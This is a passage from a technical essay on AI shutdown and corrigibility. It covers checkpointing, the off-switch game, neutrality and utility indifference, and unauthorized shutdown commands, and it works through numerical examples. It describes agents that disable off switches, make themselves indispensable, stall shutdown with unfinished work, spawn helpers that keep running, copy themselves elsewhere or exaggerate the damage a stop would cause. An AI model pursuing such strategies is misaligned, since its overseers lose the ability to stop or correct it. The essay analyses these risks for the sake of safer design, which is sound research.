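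Other systems save less. *Safe to Resume?* (2026) describes the checkpoints of LangGraph and CrewAI, two frameworks for building agents. These checkpoints keep the conversation, the progress of the task, the agent's memory and the pending steps, but not the agent's workspace or the state of running programs. An agent that was editing files could therefore resume with notes that no longer match the files. *StructAgent* (2026) tries to reduce the work of resuming by recording the smallest set of current requirements that describes the agent's progress, so the agent does not have to replay its whole history.

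A supercomputer simulation also repeats the lost steps exactly, whereas an agent built on a language model may do something else. In the experiments behind *ACRFence* (2026), restored agents inevitably made different tool calls from before, and mechanisms that detect duplicates missed them. Restoring a checkpoint also can't undo what the agent has already done to the outside world. For example, an agent that paid a bill just before a crash could pay it again with a slightly different description. *ACRFence* uses a small language model to compare each irreversible call with the earlier record and decide whether the agent is repeating itself or has legitimately taken a new course.

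Such problems add a fixed amount of work to each stop, which Young's formula leaves out. If sorting out the consequences takes 100 steps and stops come every 1,000 steps, the agent's waste rises from about 4.5% to about 14.5%. Saving more often does not reduce this extra work, but preventing stops does, so the extra work widens the difference between the careless agent and the careful one.

### When nobody is watching

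The calculations so far assume that the agent resumes immediately. If a person has to restart it, each stop also adds the time it takes someone to notice. Suppose a step takes six seconds, so that 10,000 steps of work take 16.7 hours without interruptions. The table shows how long the work takes if both agents save at their best intervals.

| Average wait before someone restarts the agent | Careless agent | Careful agent |
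|---|---|---|
| None | 17.4 hours | 16.9 hours |
| 30 minutes | 22.7 hours | 17.4 hours |
| 8 hours | 101 hours | 25 hours |

The careless agent stops about ten times during the task and the careful agent about once, so each hour of waiting per stop adds about ten hours to the careless agent's time and one hour to the careful agent's. With someone at hand, the careless agent takes about half an hour longer than the careful one. If stops usually go unnoticed for eight hours, it takes more than three days longer.

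Saving more often doesn't shorten the wait after a stop. Daly's refinement of Young's formula, which *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) gives as T = √(2C(μ + D + R)) + C, includes the downtime D and the recovery time R. Ten steps of downtime lengthen the careless agent's best interval by less than a step. *On the Combination of Silent Error Detection and Checkpointing* (2013) similarly finds that, to a first approximation, detecting an error late leaves the best interval unchanged and adds a constant loss for each error. Idle agents are a different problem from corrupted data, but in the model the wait is likewise a constant loss for each stop.

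Autonomy can also make stops more frequent. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* notes that a machine made of N identical parts fails N times as often as one part. An agent that depends on ten services that each fail once every 10,000 steps stops every 1,000 steps. An agent working alone with forty such services stops every 250 steps and wastes about 9% of its time even when it saves at the best interval. A person working alongside it might have renewed an expiring password or noticed a full disk before it caused a stop.

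Most of the waiting is avoidable. A separate program that restarts the agent within a minute of a crash would cut the careless agent's 101 hours to 17.6. But this program must distinguish crashes from shutdown commands, or it would undo shutdowns that people had ordered. It is safer for operators to control this program, because an agent that wants to keep running could use it to escape shutdown.

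### Commands given by mistake

Unlike a crash, a mistaken shutdown command reaches the agent as an ordinary shutdown signal, so it ends the trajectory even under Thornley's definition. A neutral agent won't use even one step to prevent it, for example by warning an operator who is about to stop the wrong agent.

It also won't prepare for such commands. Suppose nine out of ten unwanted stops are mistaken commands and one is a crash. An agent that counts only what it achieves before a shutdown command will plan only for crashes, which come every 10,000 steps, and save every 141 steps. Its principal also cares about the work that a mistaken command destroys, and would want a save every 45 steps. The agent's choice wastes about 7.8% of the time instead of 4.5%. Here too, software that saves on its own schedule removes the difference.

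No such fix makes the agent itself try to prevent the shutdown command. If mistaken commands come once every 10,000 steps on average, about 63% of 10,000-step tasks will include at least one. An agent that tried to prevent them would have to judge which commands were mistakes, and an agent with the wrong goals could misjudge the commands that matter most. Allowing mistaken stops is therefore an inherent drawback of an agent that doesn't try to influence the shutdown command.

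The loss from a mistaken shutdown depends on the work. If the agent was drafting a report, the report can wait until someone notices the mistake, and the principal loses a few minutes of work and the waiting time. Operators can reduce even this loss with a stop button that shows which agent it controls and requires confirmation. But if the agent was bidding in an auction that closes at five o'clock, restoring it from a saved copy at six is too late. A backup agent could take over after a crash, but it should also stop after a shutdown command, because nobody can yet tell that the command was a mistake.

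## Usefulness judged by the principal's interests

In Thornley's theorems, the standard is the agent's own goal, and by that standard an early stop is usually a loss. The agent's principal may see the same stop as a gain, as the hospital does when it halts the agent that is counting ceiling tiles. An agent whose goal is to do what is best for its principal can have a reason to accept being stopped, because the person who gives the order may know something it doesn't.

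### The value of letting a person decide

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this situation as a game between a robot and a human. The robot tries to maximise the human's utility but is unsure how much its planned action would be worth to her. It can act at once and bypass her, for example by disabling its off switch. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can defer by telling her its plan and waiting for her to allow the action or switch the robot off.

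Suppose the hospital's agent is considering closing the ward kitchen to test it for contamination. The agent believes the closure has a 0.6 probability of being worth +10 to the hospital and a 0.4 probability of being worth −20, because some patients may need meals that nobody else can prepare. The ward manager knows which value is correct.

- If the agent closes the kitchen at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2.
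- If it switches itself off, the value is 0.
- If it defers to the manager, she allows only a closure that helps, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

The best the agent can do alone is 0, so the manager's knowledge is worth 6. In general, let U be the value of the action to the human, and suppose she allows it exactly when U is at least zero. The gain from deferring is

Δ = E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

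where E stands for the average over the agent's beliefs. Δ is never negative, because in every possible case max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. It is positive whenever the agent thinks that the action might help and might also harm. Such an agent has no reason to disable its off switch or to switch itself off.

Thornley's First Theorem doesn't apply to this agent. The theorem covers choices that change only the probability of a press, but blocking the manager also changes what the agent can expect from carrying on. A closure that she has allowed is worth 10, and one that she had no chance to stop is worth −2 on average. The agent benefits from letting her decide because her decision depends on U. If lightning stopped it 40% of the time instead, waiting would be worth 0.6 × (−2) = −1.2, worse than switching itself off.

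The gain from asking first shrinks as the agent becomes more confident that its action is good. *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) uses Stuart Russell's example of an assistant deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for its user. If the assistant thinks the booking is equally likely to have any value from −40 to 60, booking at once is worth 10 and asking first is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90, booking at once is worth 40 and asking first is worth 40.5.

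### People who make mistakes

A gain this small is easily lost. A robot that is certain its action is worth 10 gets 10 by acting. If it defers to someone who makes the wrong decision one time in ten, it gets 9 on average. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is optimal for a robot certain of its action's value only if the human always decides correctly. They give the example of a self-driving car that should not let the toddler it is taking to preschool switch it off.

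The table uses the kitchen's payoffs of +10 and −20. In the last column, the manager makes the wrong decision 10% of the time, whether the closure would help or harm.

| Agent's probability that the closure helps | Best it can do alone | Deferring to a manager who is always right | Deferring to a manager who is wrong 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0 | 6 | 4.6 |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 6.8 |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 8.45 |
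| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 8.89 |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 9 |

With the fallible manager, deferring is better until the agent is about 94.7% sure, so an agent that keeps learning can stop deferring. Suppose it starts at 60% and consults several managers in turn, each independently wrong one time in ten. One approval raises its probability to 93%, so it should still let the next manager decide. A second approval raises it to 99%. If a third manager then told it to stop, its probability would fall back to 93%, and closing the kitchen would still be worth about 7.9 on average. Her order can no longer change what the agent thinks is best, so the agent has no reason to let her stop it.

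Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a related limitation. In their game, the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If there were other sources, the robot might disable its off switch, learn from them and then decide for itself.

People also make some mistakes more often than others. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, show that the robot's best choice depends on five numbers: the probability that the action helps, the average gain if it does, the average loss if it doesn't, and the probability that the human decides correctly in each of the two cases. Deferring is worth

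(chance it helps) × (chance she allows it if it helps) × (average gain) − (chance it harms) × (chance she allows it if it harms) × (average loss)

Suppose the agent is 95% sure that closing the kitchen would help, so acting alone is worth 8.5. If the manager never stops a helpful closure but misses half the harmful ones, deferring is worth 9. If she catches every harmful closure but stops half the helpful ones, deferring is worth 4.75. A manager whose only mistake is allowing harmful closures can't make deferring worse than acting alone, because the agent would have made those closures anyway. Deferring can make a confident agent less useful because people may stop helpful actions.

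### How much doubt to build in

Since a robot defers more when it is uncertain about what people want, a designer might make it more uncertain than the evidence warrants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a robot that serves an unfamiliar customer and gets a noisy signal of her preferences. The robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Extra uncertainty strengthened its incentive to defer but made it less useful, because a robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action to propose. The loss was greater when the robot had more actions to choose from.

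Too little doubt is also a problem. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, criticise Wängberg and colleagues for modelling an irrational human as someone who minimises her own utility, and for leaving out how the robot learns what she wants. In their version, the human first reveals some preferences and the robot estimates her utility from them. If she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it stays under supervision only if it also models how uncertain its estimate is, rather than relying on a single best guess. Even then, deference isn't guaranteed. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the same result and leaves open what happens if the robot and the human interact repeatedly, as an agent and its principal usually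 do.

Benavoli and colleagues also show that the usual way of collecting preferences can make people look less reliable than they are. Developers often ask someone which of two answers from a language model is better, without letting her say that she can't compare them. She may then pick one answer today and the other tomorrow, which looks like a mistake. Suppose she can't compare the answers in half of all pairs and picks at random, but chooses correctly in the rest. A robot that assumes one answer is always better for her would estimate that she is wrong 25% of the time. If it applied that rate to the kitchen decision, it would stop deferring once it was 86% sure. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the robot's model of the person must allow for preferential gaps.

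An agent can also be confidently wrong because its programmers made an error. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, a safe action is worth 1 to the human, and a risky one is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The human knows which value the risky action has. In 10% of cases, a sign error in the robot's reward function makes it value the −50 outcome at +54. The robot then prefers the risky action in either case and treats any instruction to the contrary as a mistake. This causes a loss of 50 in 5% of all cases, which lowers the average by 2.5. Since no outcome is worth more than 2, the average is negative, and the human would do better not to use the robot.

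An off switch doesn't help if the robot is free to ignore it, because the faulty robot does. If its programmers hard-code it to stop on command, the human can recommend the safe action and shut the robot down if it takes the risky one. She then gets 1 in the 90% of cases without the error and 0 in the others, an average of 0.9. But if the robot can avoid situations where the switch works, it does so, and the average is negative again. The paper therefore recommends a small shutdown module that programmers can verify separately, and an agent with no incentive to remove it. The module matters most when the agent's beliefs about its principal are wrong, which is also when the off-switch game gives no protection.

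### Agents that avoid or mishear the answer

Neth gives two further reasons why an agent that wants to serve its user might not defer. One is that it might not value learning. Deferring helps for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse on average, a result that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. His proof assumes that the agent maximises expected utility and is certain that it will update its beliefs correctly.

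An agent that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes may avoid information because it could be misleading. Designers might want such an agent, since many people share this attitude to risk. Even an agent that maximises expected utility can't be certain that it will update correctly, because exact updating takes too much computation in large problems and any physical system can malfunction. Neth shows that any such doubt makes it rational to refuse free information in some situation.

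He doesn't estimate how common these situations are. The other reason, that the agent might misunderstand the answer, is easier to quantify. In the kitchen example, where the agent is only 60% sure, deferring is still better than the best it can do alone unless it mistakes yes for no, and no for yes, more than 43% of the time. With a hotel worth between −10 and 90, booking without asking becomes the better choice at an error rate of just over 1.2%. Imperfect communication is therefore mainly a problem for agents that are already confident, and those are the agents a principal would most need to be able to stop if their confidence were misplaced.

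### When the agent knows more

The game also assumes that the human knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In one example, a user wants an assistant to delete some files. Only the user knows her operating system version, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is the legacy or modern type. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

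| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | +3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always defers, the user has to decide without knowing whether the code is legacy or modern. She stops the assistant on version 1.0, where running the code is worth −1 on average, and allows it on version 2.0, where running the code is worth 2, so the overall average is 1. She does better if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and defers only on modern code. Legacy code is then worth 1 on average and modern code 2.5, so the overall average is 1.75. The user is therefore best served when the assistant sometimes runs code without asking her, even though she is perfectly rational and the assistant shares her interests.

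Garber and colleagues prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can make every decision without loss. When each party knows something the other doesn't, giving the user more information can make the best assistant defer less. In a variant with three system versions, a user who sees only the first digit of the version number does best with an assistant that always defers, and the average payoff is 1. If she sees the whole number, the best assistant runs one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises to 4/3.

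The problem disappears if the assistant can tell the user what it knows. If she learned the type of code before deciding, she would allow only the two combinations with positive values. The average value would then be 2, compared with 1.75 if the assistant bypassed her. Garber and colleagues prove that an assistant able to communicate everything it observes can always defer without loss. Partial communication doesn't guarantee this, and can even make the assistant defer less. An agent that can explain itself briefly therefore has much less reason to act alone than one whose knowledge would take its principal hours to absorb.

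Nayebi, like Benavoli and colleagues, would prevent an agent from making this trade-off by ranking obedience above the task, so that no gain on the task, however large, can justify disobeying. Nayebi's agent defers even when it knows more than the human, and even if the human sometimes decides wrongly. If such an agent couldn't describe the code, its user would get an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. Garber and colleagues give a reason she might still prefer it. The payoffs in a model may not capture everything she cares about, so the policy with the highest payoff isn't necessarily best for her.

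### A shutdown request as evidence

So far, the person has decided after the agent chooses whether to defer. Thorstad considers what changes if people ask the agent to stop before it decides whether to interfere with the button. He argues that an agent may have an unconditional preference for carrying on and a conditional preference for stopping when asked, as his dog does with food it finds in the street. He thinks Thornley's First Theorem describes only the unconditional preference.

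Thorstad gives two reasons why the request could change the agent's preference. First, the request is evidence that carrying on may be disastrous, especially if people can say how worried they are. An agent that takes this evidence seriously may want to stop even if it doesn't care about the button itself. Second, interfering would now mean defying an order. An agent that cares about respecting people's wishes would object to that, and so would not meet Thornley's condition that the agent doesn't care whether it interfered.

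The strength of a stop request as evidence of harm depends on why people usually stop agents. Suppose one run in 1,000 is harmful and operators stop 90% of those, but they also stop 5% of harmless runs because of budgets or maintenance. A request to stop without a reason then raises the probability of harm from 0.1% to about 1.8%. If the harm would be a loss of 1,000 and finishing the task a gain of 10, the agent should stop. If the loss would be only 100, the evidence alone doesn't justify stopping. Giving a reason can make the request stronger evidence, but to comply with routine stops, the agent has to value compliance itself.

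Thornley's premise is that developers can't yet reliably create agents that always do what people want. Thorstad replies that an agent that sometimes fails to do what people want is very different from one that cares so little about them that it causes a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He gives the example of his dog, which often disobeys him but won't eat him. Elsewhere, he adds that an existential catastrophe would greatly hinder many of the goals an agent might have.

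How far the argument goes depends on how much weight the agent gives to people's interests. Suppose the hospital's agent can discover 100 more facts if it continues, each worth 1 to it. A warning raises its estimate of the harm to patients from 1 to 500, and it weighs each unit of harm as some fraction of a fact's value. It stops if that fraction is more than about 0.2, so it can be far from fully aligned and still obey. If the fraction is zero, the harm gives it no reason to stop, because harm to the patients on one ward, unlike a global catastrophe, wouldn't get in the way of discovering facts. The agent then learns from the warning only that someone is about to press the button, which gives it a reason to act quickly.

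Thorstad is right that the theorems don't show agents to be this indifferent to people. But people want an off switch partly in case training has gone wrong in a way they haven't noticed, and one way it could go wrong is by producing an agent that doesn't care about them. His argument is a reason to think the switch is less likely to fail, but it doesn't protect people if the agent's values are the problem.

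The dog example also leaves out what happens before the command. A dog that always drops food when told to may still learn to eat out of its owner's sight. An agent could likewise obey every request it receives but arrange to receive fewer of them, which would violate Thornley's ban on preventing the shutdown command. An agent that wants to do what is best for its principal has less reason to do this than one that has merely learned to obey, because it expects to learn something useful from the request.

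### When the principal is better off with an agent that stops

In the off-switch game, an agent either asks permission or bypasses the human, and asking is assumed to take no effort. But if the agent is 99% sure that closing the kitchen will help, asking a manager who is always right gains only 0.2, which may not be worth her time. A shutdownable agent can instead start work without asking and leave the shutdown button alone, so the manager only needs to step in when something looks wrong. This takes almost none of her time, but it protects her only if she can notice a problem before the damage is done.

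The principal must also decide how far to trust the agent's estimates. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that the closure will help, and the manager is wrong 10% of the time. If the agent's confidence is justified, the hospital does 0.81 worse when the manager decides than when the agent acts alone. If closures like this help only 80% of the time, the hospital does 2.8 better when she decides. So if the hospital thinks there is more than about a 22% chance that the agent is overconfident in this way, it is better off with an agent that always defers. The agent can't reliably make this comparison itself, since an overconfident agent will also tend to overestimate its own accuracy.

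The size of the possible harm matters even more. If a bad closure caused a loss of 1,000 instead of 20, the agent would have to be 99.89% sure before acting alone was better than deferring to the same fallible manager. When an action could do great damage, even a person who often makes mistakes is worth obeying, as long as she usually recognises the damage.

An agent that stops on command is more useful to its principal than one that doesn't when she knows something the agent doesn't, when a wrong action would do much more harm than a needless stop, or when she has no good evidence that the agent's judgment is reliable. It is less useful when its confidence is justified, she often stops good work, and it can't explain its reasons in time. Wängberg and colleagues mention trading in milliseconds as a task that people are too slow to supervise.

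## The state an agent leaves behind when it stops

In the off-switch game, a robot that switches itself off gets a payoff of 0, as though stopping left everything as it was. That is roughly true of an agent that only reads documents and finds facts. But an agent that stops halfway through changing something can leave it worse than if it had never started. Soares and colleagues raise this problem at the end of their paper. An agent that runs on one computer and has hardly touched the outside world could save itself to disk and turn off the power. But if it has started constructing a building, halting all its heavy machinery at once could endanger people nearby, and dismantling everything it has built could require parts of the agent to keep running for hours or days.

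### Halfway through a database

Suppose a shop's agent has to move a customer database of 100 tables to a new server. It can move the tables one at a time, deleting each from the old server as it goes, which takes 100 steps. Or it can copy all the tables, spend 10 steps checking the copies, and then switch the shop's website to the new server in one step, for a total of 111 steps. If it stops after step 50, the first method leaves half the tables on each server and the website down, while the second leaves the old database complete and the website working.

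Suppose a finished job is worth 100 to the shop, minus 0.1 for each step. A broken website is worth −500, and an abandoned copy is worth 0. A utility-indifferent agent plans as though nobody will stop it, because it receives a reward that compensates for being stopped.

| Method | Value if nobody stops the agent | Value if someone stops it halfway | Payment if someone stops it | Value to the agent either way |
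|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move the tables | 90 | −500 | 590 | 90 |
| Copy the tables | 88.9 | 0 | 88.9 | 88.9 |

Copying the tables is better for the shop if the chance of a stop halfway is more than about 0.22%. The indifferent agent moves them instead, even if that chance is 99%. Its shutdown goal counts the broken website, but its compensatory reward is the normal value minus the shutdown value, so the reward rises to offset the damage.

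*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) shows the same neglect in simulations of a car factory, where the agent should make petrol cars until someone presses a button and electric cars afterwards. In one simulation, a physical process is going to disable the agent's ability to make electric cars. The agent could prevent this by making one fewer petrol car, but an indifferent agent doesn't. In another, the agent knows exactly when the button will be pressed, yet it spends the last step before the press upgrading petrol production and never uses the upgrade.

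As a remedy, the paper subtracts 10,000 from the agent's score whenever the factory reaches a state from which an agent pursuing only the shutdown goal could not achieve a set minimum. With this penalty, the agent gives up the petrol car. The penalty does not depend on the timing of the press, so it gives the agent no reason to speed up or delay the press. The paper also adds a sixth requirement to Soares and colleagues' list: an agent should have a reason to maintain the sensors and actuators that a minimally successful shutdown needs. For the shop's agent, these would include the password to the old server and the record of which tables it has moved.

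Causal indifference, which scores a run with a button press and a run without one together, makes an agent prepare for a stop only in the respects that its shutdown goal measures. If that goal counts the broken website, moving scores 90 − 500 = −410 and copying scores 88.9, so the agent copies. *Human Control* uses a shutdown goal that penalises only a failure to stop. The agent can stop completely with either method, so moving scores 90, copying scores 88.9, and the agent moves.

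An agent that is neutral about run length has the same weakness if its goal counts nothing after the shutdown signal. Suppose the signal may arrive after 50, 105 or 120 steps, and the agent follows Neutrality+, adding its results at each length with equal weights. If the broken website doesn't count, moving scores 0 + 90 + 90 = 180, and copying scores 0 + 0 + 88.9 = 88.9. If the goal also counts the condition of the database when the signal arrives, moving falls to −320 and the agent copies. A neutral agent can care about what it leaves behind, but designers have to write that into its goal.

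### Caution

The last of Carey and Everitt's three conditions is that shutdown itself must be harmless. They call an agent cautious if people can always shut it down "without disutility", which in the notation used earlier means

E[U | do(S = 0)] ≥ 0

U is again the person's utility, and S = 0 means that the agent and any helpers it has built have shut down.

Their proof that an obedient agent leaves the person no worse off than neutral relies on caution for its last step. A watchful person asks for a shutdown whenever she can expect to do worse by letting the agent carry on than by shutting it down, and the agent obeys. On average, she therefore does at least as well as if the agent had always shut down. If the agent is cautious, always shutting down is worth at least 0 to her, where 0 is neutral.

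Without this condition, an agent could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable, without ever disobeying an order. Suppose the shop's agent keeps the only record of which tables are on which server. Stopping it would take the shop offline for days, so a sensible manager would leave it running even if she disliked much of what it does. Carey and Everitt's other conditions, obedience and a watchful person, don't rule this out, because they guarantee only that she does no worse than she would by shutting the agent down. That gives her little protection once the agent has made shutdown ruinous.

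The condition concerns the average value of shutting an agent down. If shutdown has a 99% chance of being worth 1 and a 1% chance of being worth −30, the average is 0.69 and the agent counts as cautious. Whether an agent meets the condition also depends on who is around it. A surgical robot that stops between opening and closing a patient does great harm if it works alone, but perhaps very little if a surgeon is standing by to take over.

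Utility indifference doesn't make an agent cautious. Carey and Everitt's result in its favour assumes that every course of action is harmless to interrupt, but interrupting an agent while it is moving the tables can cause harm.

### Helpers that keep running

Programs that an agent started can also keep running after it stops. Suppose the shop's agent has started a helper program that transfers new orders to the new server every minute and deletes them from the old one. If only the agent stops, the helper will keep deleting orders from the database that the website still uses. Carey and Everitt model the agent's decision to obey separately from the shutdown itself, partly because helpers an agent made earlier may leave it unable to bring about a shutdown even when it obeys in full.

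An agent doesn't need a strong motive to create such helpers. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* points out that the physical or computing resources in a shutdown mechanism may be useful for something else. In its examples, an agent with a miscalculated payment gets around the mechanism for even a trivial reward. The same reasoning applies to an agent that builds a successor without the mechanism.

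In the car factory, the agent can build a second petrol line run by a helper. A helper that obeys a stop signal costs the same as one that ignores it, so the indifferent agent has no preference between them. The agent with the extra penalty builds the obedient helper but sends the signal only after the button press. The signal takes one step to arrive, so the line makes another 10 petrol cars in the meantime. Cutting the agent's compensation to 90% also makes it choose the obedient helper, but gives it a weak incentive to influence the button press.

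Both remedies miss a helper that builds only petrol engines. The factory's shutdown goal counts finished cars, so none of the simulated agents has a reason to ensure that such a helper can stop. A designer could penalise every helper that people cannot stop, but would have to define "helper" and "stopped" without loopholes. The paper predicts that advanced agents will build mostly stoppable helpers anyway, because an agent that may change its plans wants to be able to redirect them. That is plausible, but the agent would control those helpers, which doesn't help the principal once the agent has stopped.

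The same paper describes a stop button that would suit helpers better. An operations centre regularly sends the agent signed messages giving it permission to continue, and people stop the agent by no longer sending them. If each helper needed these messages too, it would stop when they stopped, even if the agent had lost track of it. A network failure would also stop the helper, at whatever point in its work it had reached.

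Stopping every helper can also do harm. The paper describes an agent that subsidises a hobby club whose members build petrol engines for its cars. The agent would probably end the subsidy when it stops, but it is unclear whether it may disband the club or must prevent the members from starting another with their own money. The paper suggests starting from property rights, so that the agent shuts down only what belongs to it. Soares and colleagues add that designers can't just require an agent to keep its helpers stoppable above all else, because it might then spend a lot of resources repeatedly checking that they would stop.

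### How machines stop

IEC 60204-1, the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. The last column applies them, by analogy, to the shop's agent.

| Category | What happens to the machine | Equivalent for the database agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Power to the moving parts goes off at once | Operators end the process and revoke its passwords |
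| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled stop under power, and then the power goes off | The agent restores a working database, and then loses access |
| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled stop and the power stays on | The agent stops changing data but keeps its access |

Cutting the power isn't always the quickest or safest way to stop a machine. A heavy saw blade may spin for a long time without power, but a motor can brake it. A robot arm may need power to hold its load. The standard therefore allows an emergency stop to be category 0 or category 1, depending on a risk assessment. It doesn't allow category 2, which leaves the power on, because the machine could start moving again.

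In a category 1 stop, a machine follows a braking sequence that its designers fixed in advance. A separate circuit can cut the power after a set delay even if the blade is still turning, so the machine doesn't decide whether it gets more time. An AI agent that winds down its own work chooses the steps as it goes, so how well it winds down is limited by how well it understands the situation.

### Two bad stops on the road

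On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi. According to the California Department of Motor Vehicles, which suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, the taxi braked hard, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, travelling about 20 feet and reaching 7 miles per hour. In a recall report to the US road safety regulator that November, Cruise said the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the taxi tried to leave the traffic lane instead of staying where it was. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change this response.

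Pulling over is usually a good way to end a trip, since a car at the roadside is in less danger than one in a traffic lane. But the Cruise car pulled over because it had misjudged what had just happened. If it had cut power to its wheels after the impact, it would not have dragged the pedestrian.

Waymo's cars had the opposite problem on 20 December 2025, when a power cut in San Francisco put traffic lights out across much of the city. Some of the company's driverless taxis stopped and stayed at dark junctions, which added to the congestion. Waymo said afterwards that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm that it is safe to go. They had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the outage produced so many requests at once that some cars waited a long time for an answer. One car waiting at a junction does little harm, but many waiting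 at the same time can block the streets that emergency vehicles need.

Nobody had ordered any of these cars to shut down, so their behavior is not evidence about whether an agent will obey such an order. It does show that a stopping rule that is sensible for most trips can fail in rare conditions, either because the car moves too much or because it moves too little.

### Why tidying up leads to delay

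An agent told to stop partway through moving a database's tables may leave the database broken if it doesn't care what it leaves behind. If it does care, it has a reason to ask for more time. At step 50, it needs about 50 more steps either to finish the move or to put everything back, and until then it has reason to think the stop command was badly timed. Some definitions of safety permit such a delay, including the one in *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents*, which lets an agent resist shutdown temporarily as long as it shuts down later.

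The delay matters most when the principal stops the agent because she suspects that something is wrong with it. Suppose that tidying up saves 500 if the agent is sound. If it is faulty, its tidying saves nothing, and each extra step does 100 worth of damage. Let q be the probability that the agent is faulty and n the number of steps it wants. The manager should allow the delay only if

q × n × 100 < (1 − q) × 500

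For 50 steps, q has to be below about 9%. For 5 steps, it only has to be below 50%.

A rule that gives agents as long as they need to clear up would also give an agent that wants to keep running a reason to always have something unfinished. It could choose to move the tables for that reason. Soares and colleagues warn that any shutdown policy that requires an agent to dispose of dangerous materials can be followed to the letter in ways that defeat its purpose.

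A neutral agent has less reason to stall, because it won't give up anything to make its run longer. But if its run ends with the shutdown signal, its preferences between runs don't determine what it should do afterward, so it still needs a separate procedure for winding down.

### Limits, safe midpoints and chosen procedures

Operators could allow a fixed grace period, after which something outside the agent cuts its access, as a timer does in a category 1 stop. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* allows the definition of a safe state to include a time limit, for example by counting an agent as safe only if it has shut down within five minutes of being deployed. A limit that starts with the shutdown command would cap the delay in the same way. But ten steps would be too few for an agent that needs 50 to restore the website, and may be enough for a badly motivated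 agent with full permissions to copy itself elsewhere. The limit works better if the agent also loses every permission it doesn't need for tidying up.

Copying the tables instead of moving them makes the grace period almost unnecessary. The job then has only one critical step, the switch to the new server, and the shop can stop the agent before or after it without losing the website. This takes 11 extra steps and enough storage for two databases. Carey and Everitt's idea of training agents to prefer small or reversible effects would apply this more generally, without requiring designers to know everything the person values. But an agent trained this way may also avoid useful work that is hard to reverse, and the preference does not by itself stop the agent's helpers.

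The principal can also choose the procedure, since she usually knows why she wants the agent to stop. For routine maintenance, she could tell it to finish the current table and restore a working database. If she suspected sabotage, she would revoke its passwords and accept a broken website. But she may depend on the agent to tell her what an immediate stop would do. An agent that wanted more time could exaggerate the damage, and an honest one could misjudge it, as the Cruise car misjudged the collision.

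She can avoid relying on the agent during shutdown by settling the procedure before the work starts and having a separate program carry it out. For instance, the software that saves the agent's progress from outside could restore the old database after the agent has lost access. The agent then has no reason to delay shutdown to protect the database.

These measures work best together. If the agent keeps the website working throughout, its grace period can be short, and a manager who stops it suddenly loses little. Some jobs have no safe stopping point partway through. For those, the principal has to decide before the agent begins whether anyone could take over if she stopped it.

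## Shutdown commands from people without authority

A rival might switch off a company's agent to cause an outage, and a thief might switch off a guard robot to get past it. An agent that won't sacrifice anything to keep running also won't sacrifice anything to keep these people away from its shutdown button.

Suppose the fact-discovering agent finds one fact per step, and its owners plan to shut it down after 1,000 steps. There is a 50% chance that a thief gets the button's password and presses the button after 100 steps. The agent could spend one step changing the password, which would cut that chance to 1%. Its owners would want it to, because it would then find 990 facts on average instead of 550. A neutral agent leaves the password alone, because changing it means finding 99 facts instead of 100 if the thief presses the button, and 999 instead of 1,000 if not.

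The thief can also offer the agent one fact in exchange for the password. The agent then gets 101 facts if the run is short and 1,001 if it is long, so Neutrality requires it to accept, even if the trade makes an early stop almost certain. Owners could retrain the agent to care about not trading away passwords, as Thornley suggests for theft, but only if they still have the agent.

If only the shutdown signal counts as the end of a run, the same agent would defend itself against a thief who tries to unplug it. Guarding the plug takes one step but raises the average from 550 facts to 990 for runs of the same length, so the agent does it. The weakness is therefore limited to strangers who use the owners' shutdown signal.

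### What Thornley and his critics say

Thornley doesn't discuss strangers who press the button. An earlier post by Thornley about POST describes the task as designing a useful agent that leaves the button working and "within our control". This assumes that the owners already control the button. An agent that sold the password would fail this requirement, but one that let a thief steal it might meet it.

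The post comes closest to addressing this problem in its list of open issues, where Thornley writes that other agents might be able to manipulate neutral agents into doing undesirable things for a very small payment. He adds that he hasn't thought much about this. The sale of the password is an example of such manipulation.

One commenter under the post called it irrational for an agent to care about every obstacle to its goals except shutdown, and gave hostile agents as an example of an obstacle that overlaps with shutdown. Thornley replied that an agent can have such preferences if it has preferential gaps, and that no theorem requires it to fill those gaps to avoid being exploited. This answers the charge of irrationality, but it doesn't help an owner whose agent does nothing to stop a hostile person from pressing the shutdown button.

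Another commenter imagined two agents that pay each other to resist shutdown, perhaps with money from a third party that isn't neutral. Thornley took this possibility seriously because a neutral agent may resist if someone covers what it loses by resisting. His partial answer was that a neutral agent won't pay to hide such an offer, so people can notice it and shut down the agent that made it. This answer doesn't apply to a human rival, who would pay to keep the offer secret. Outsiders could then keep an agent running against its owners' wishes, as well as stopping it.

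### Cones and planted orders

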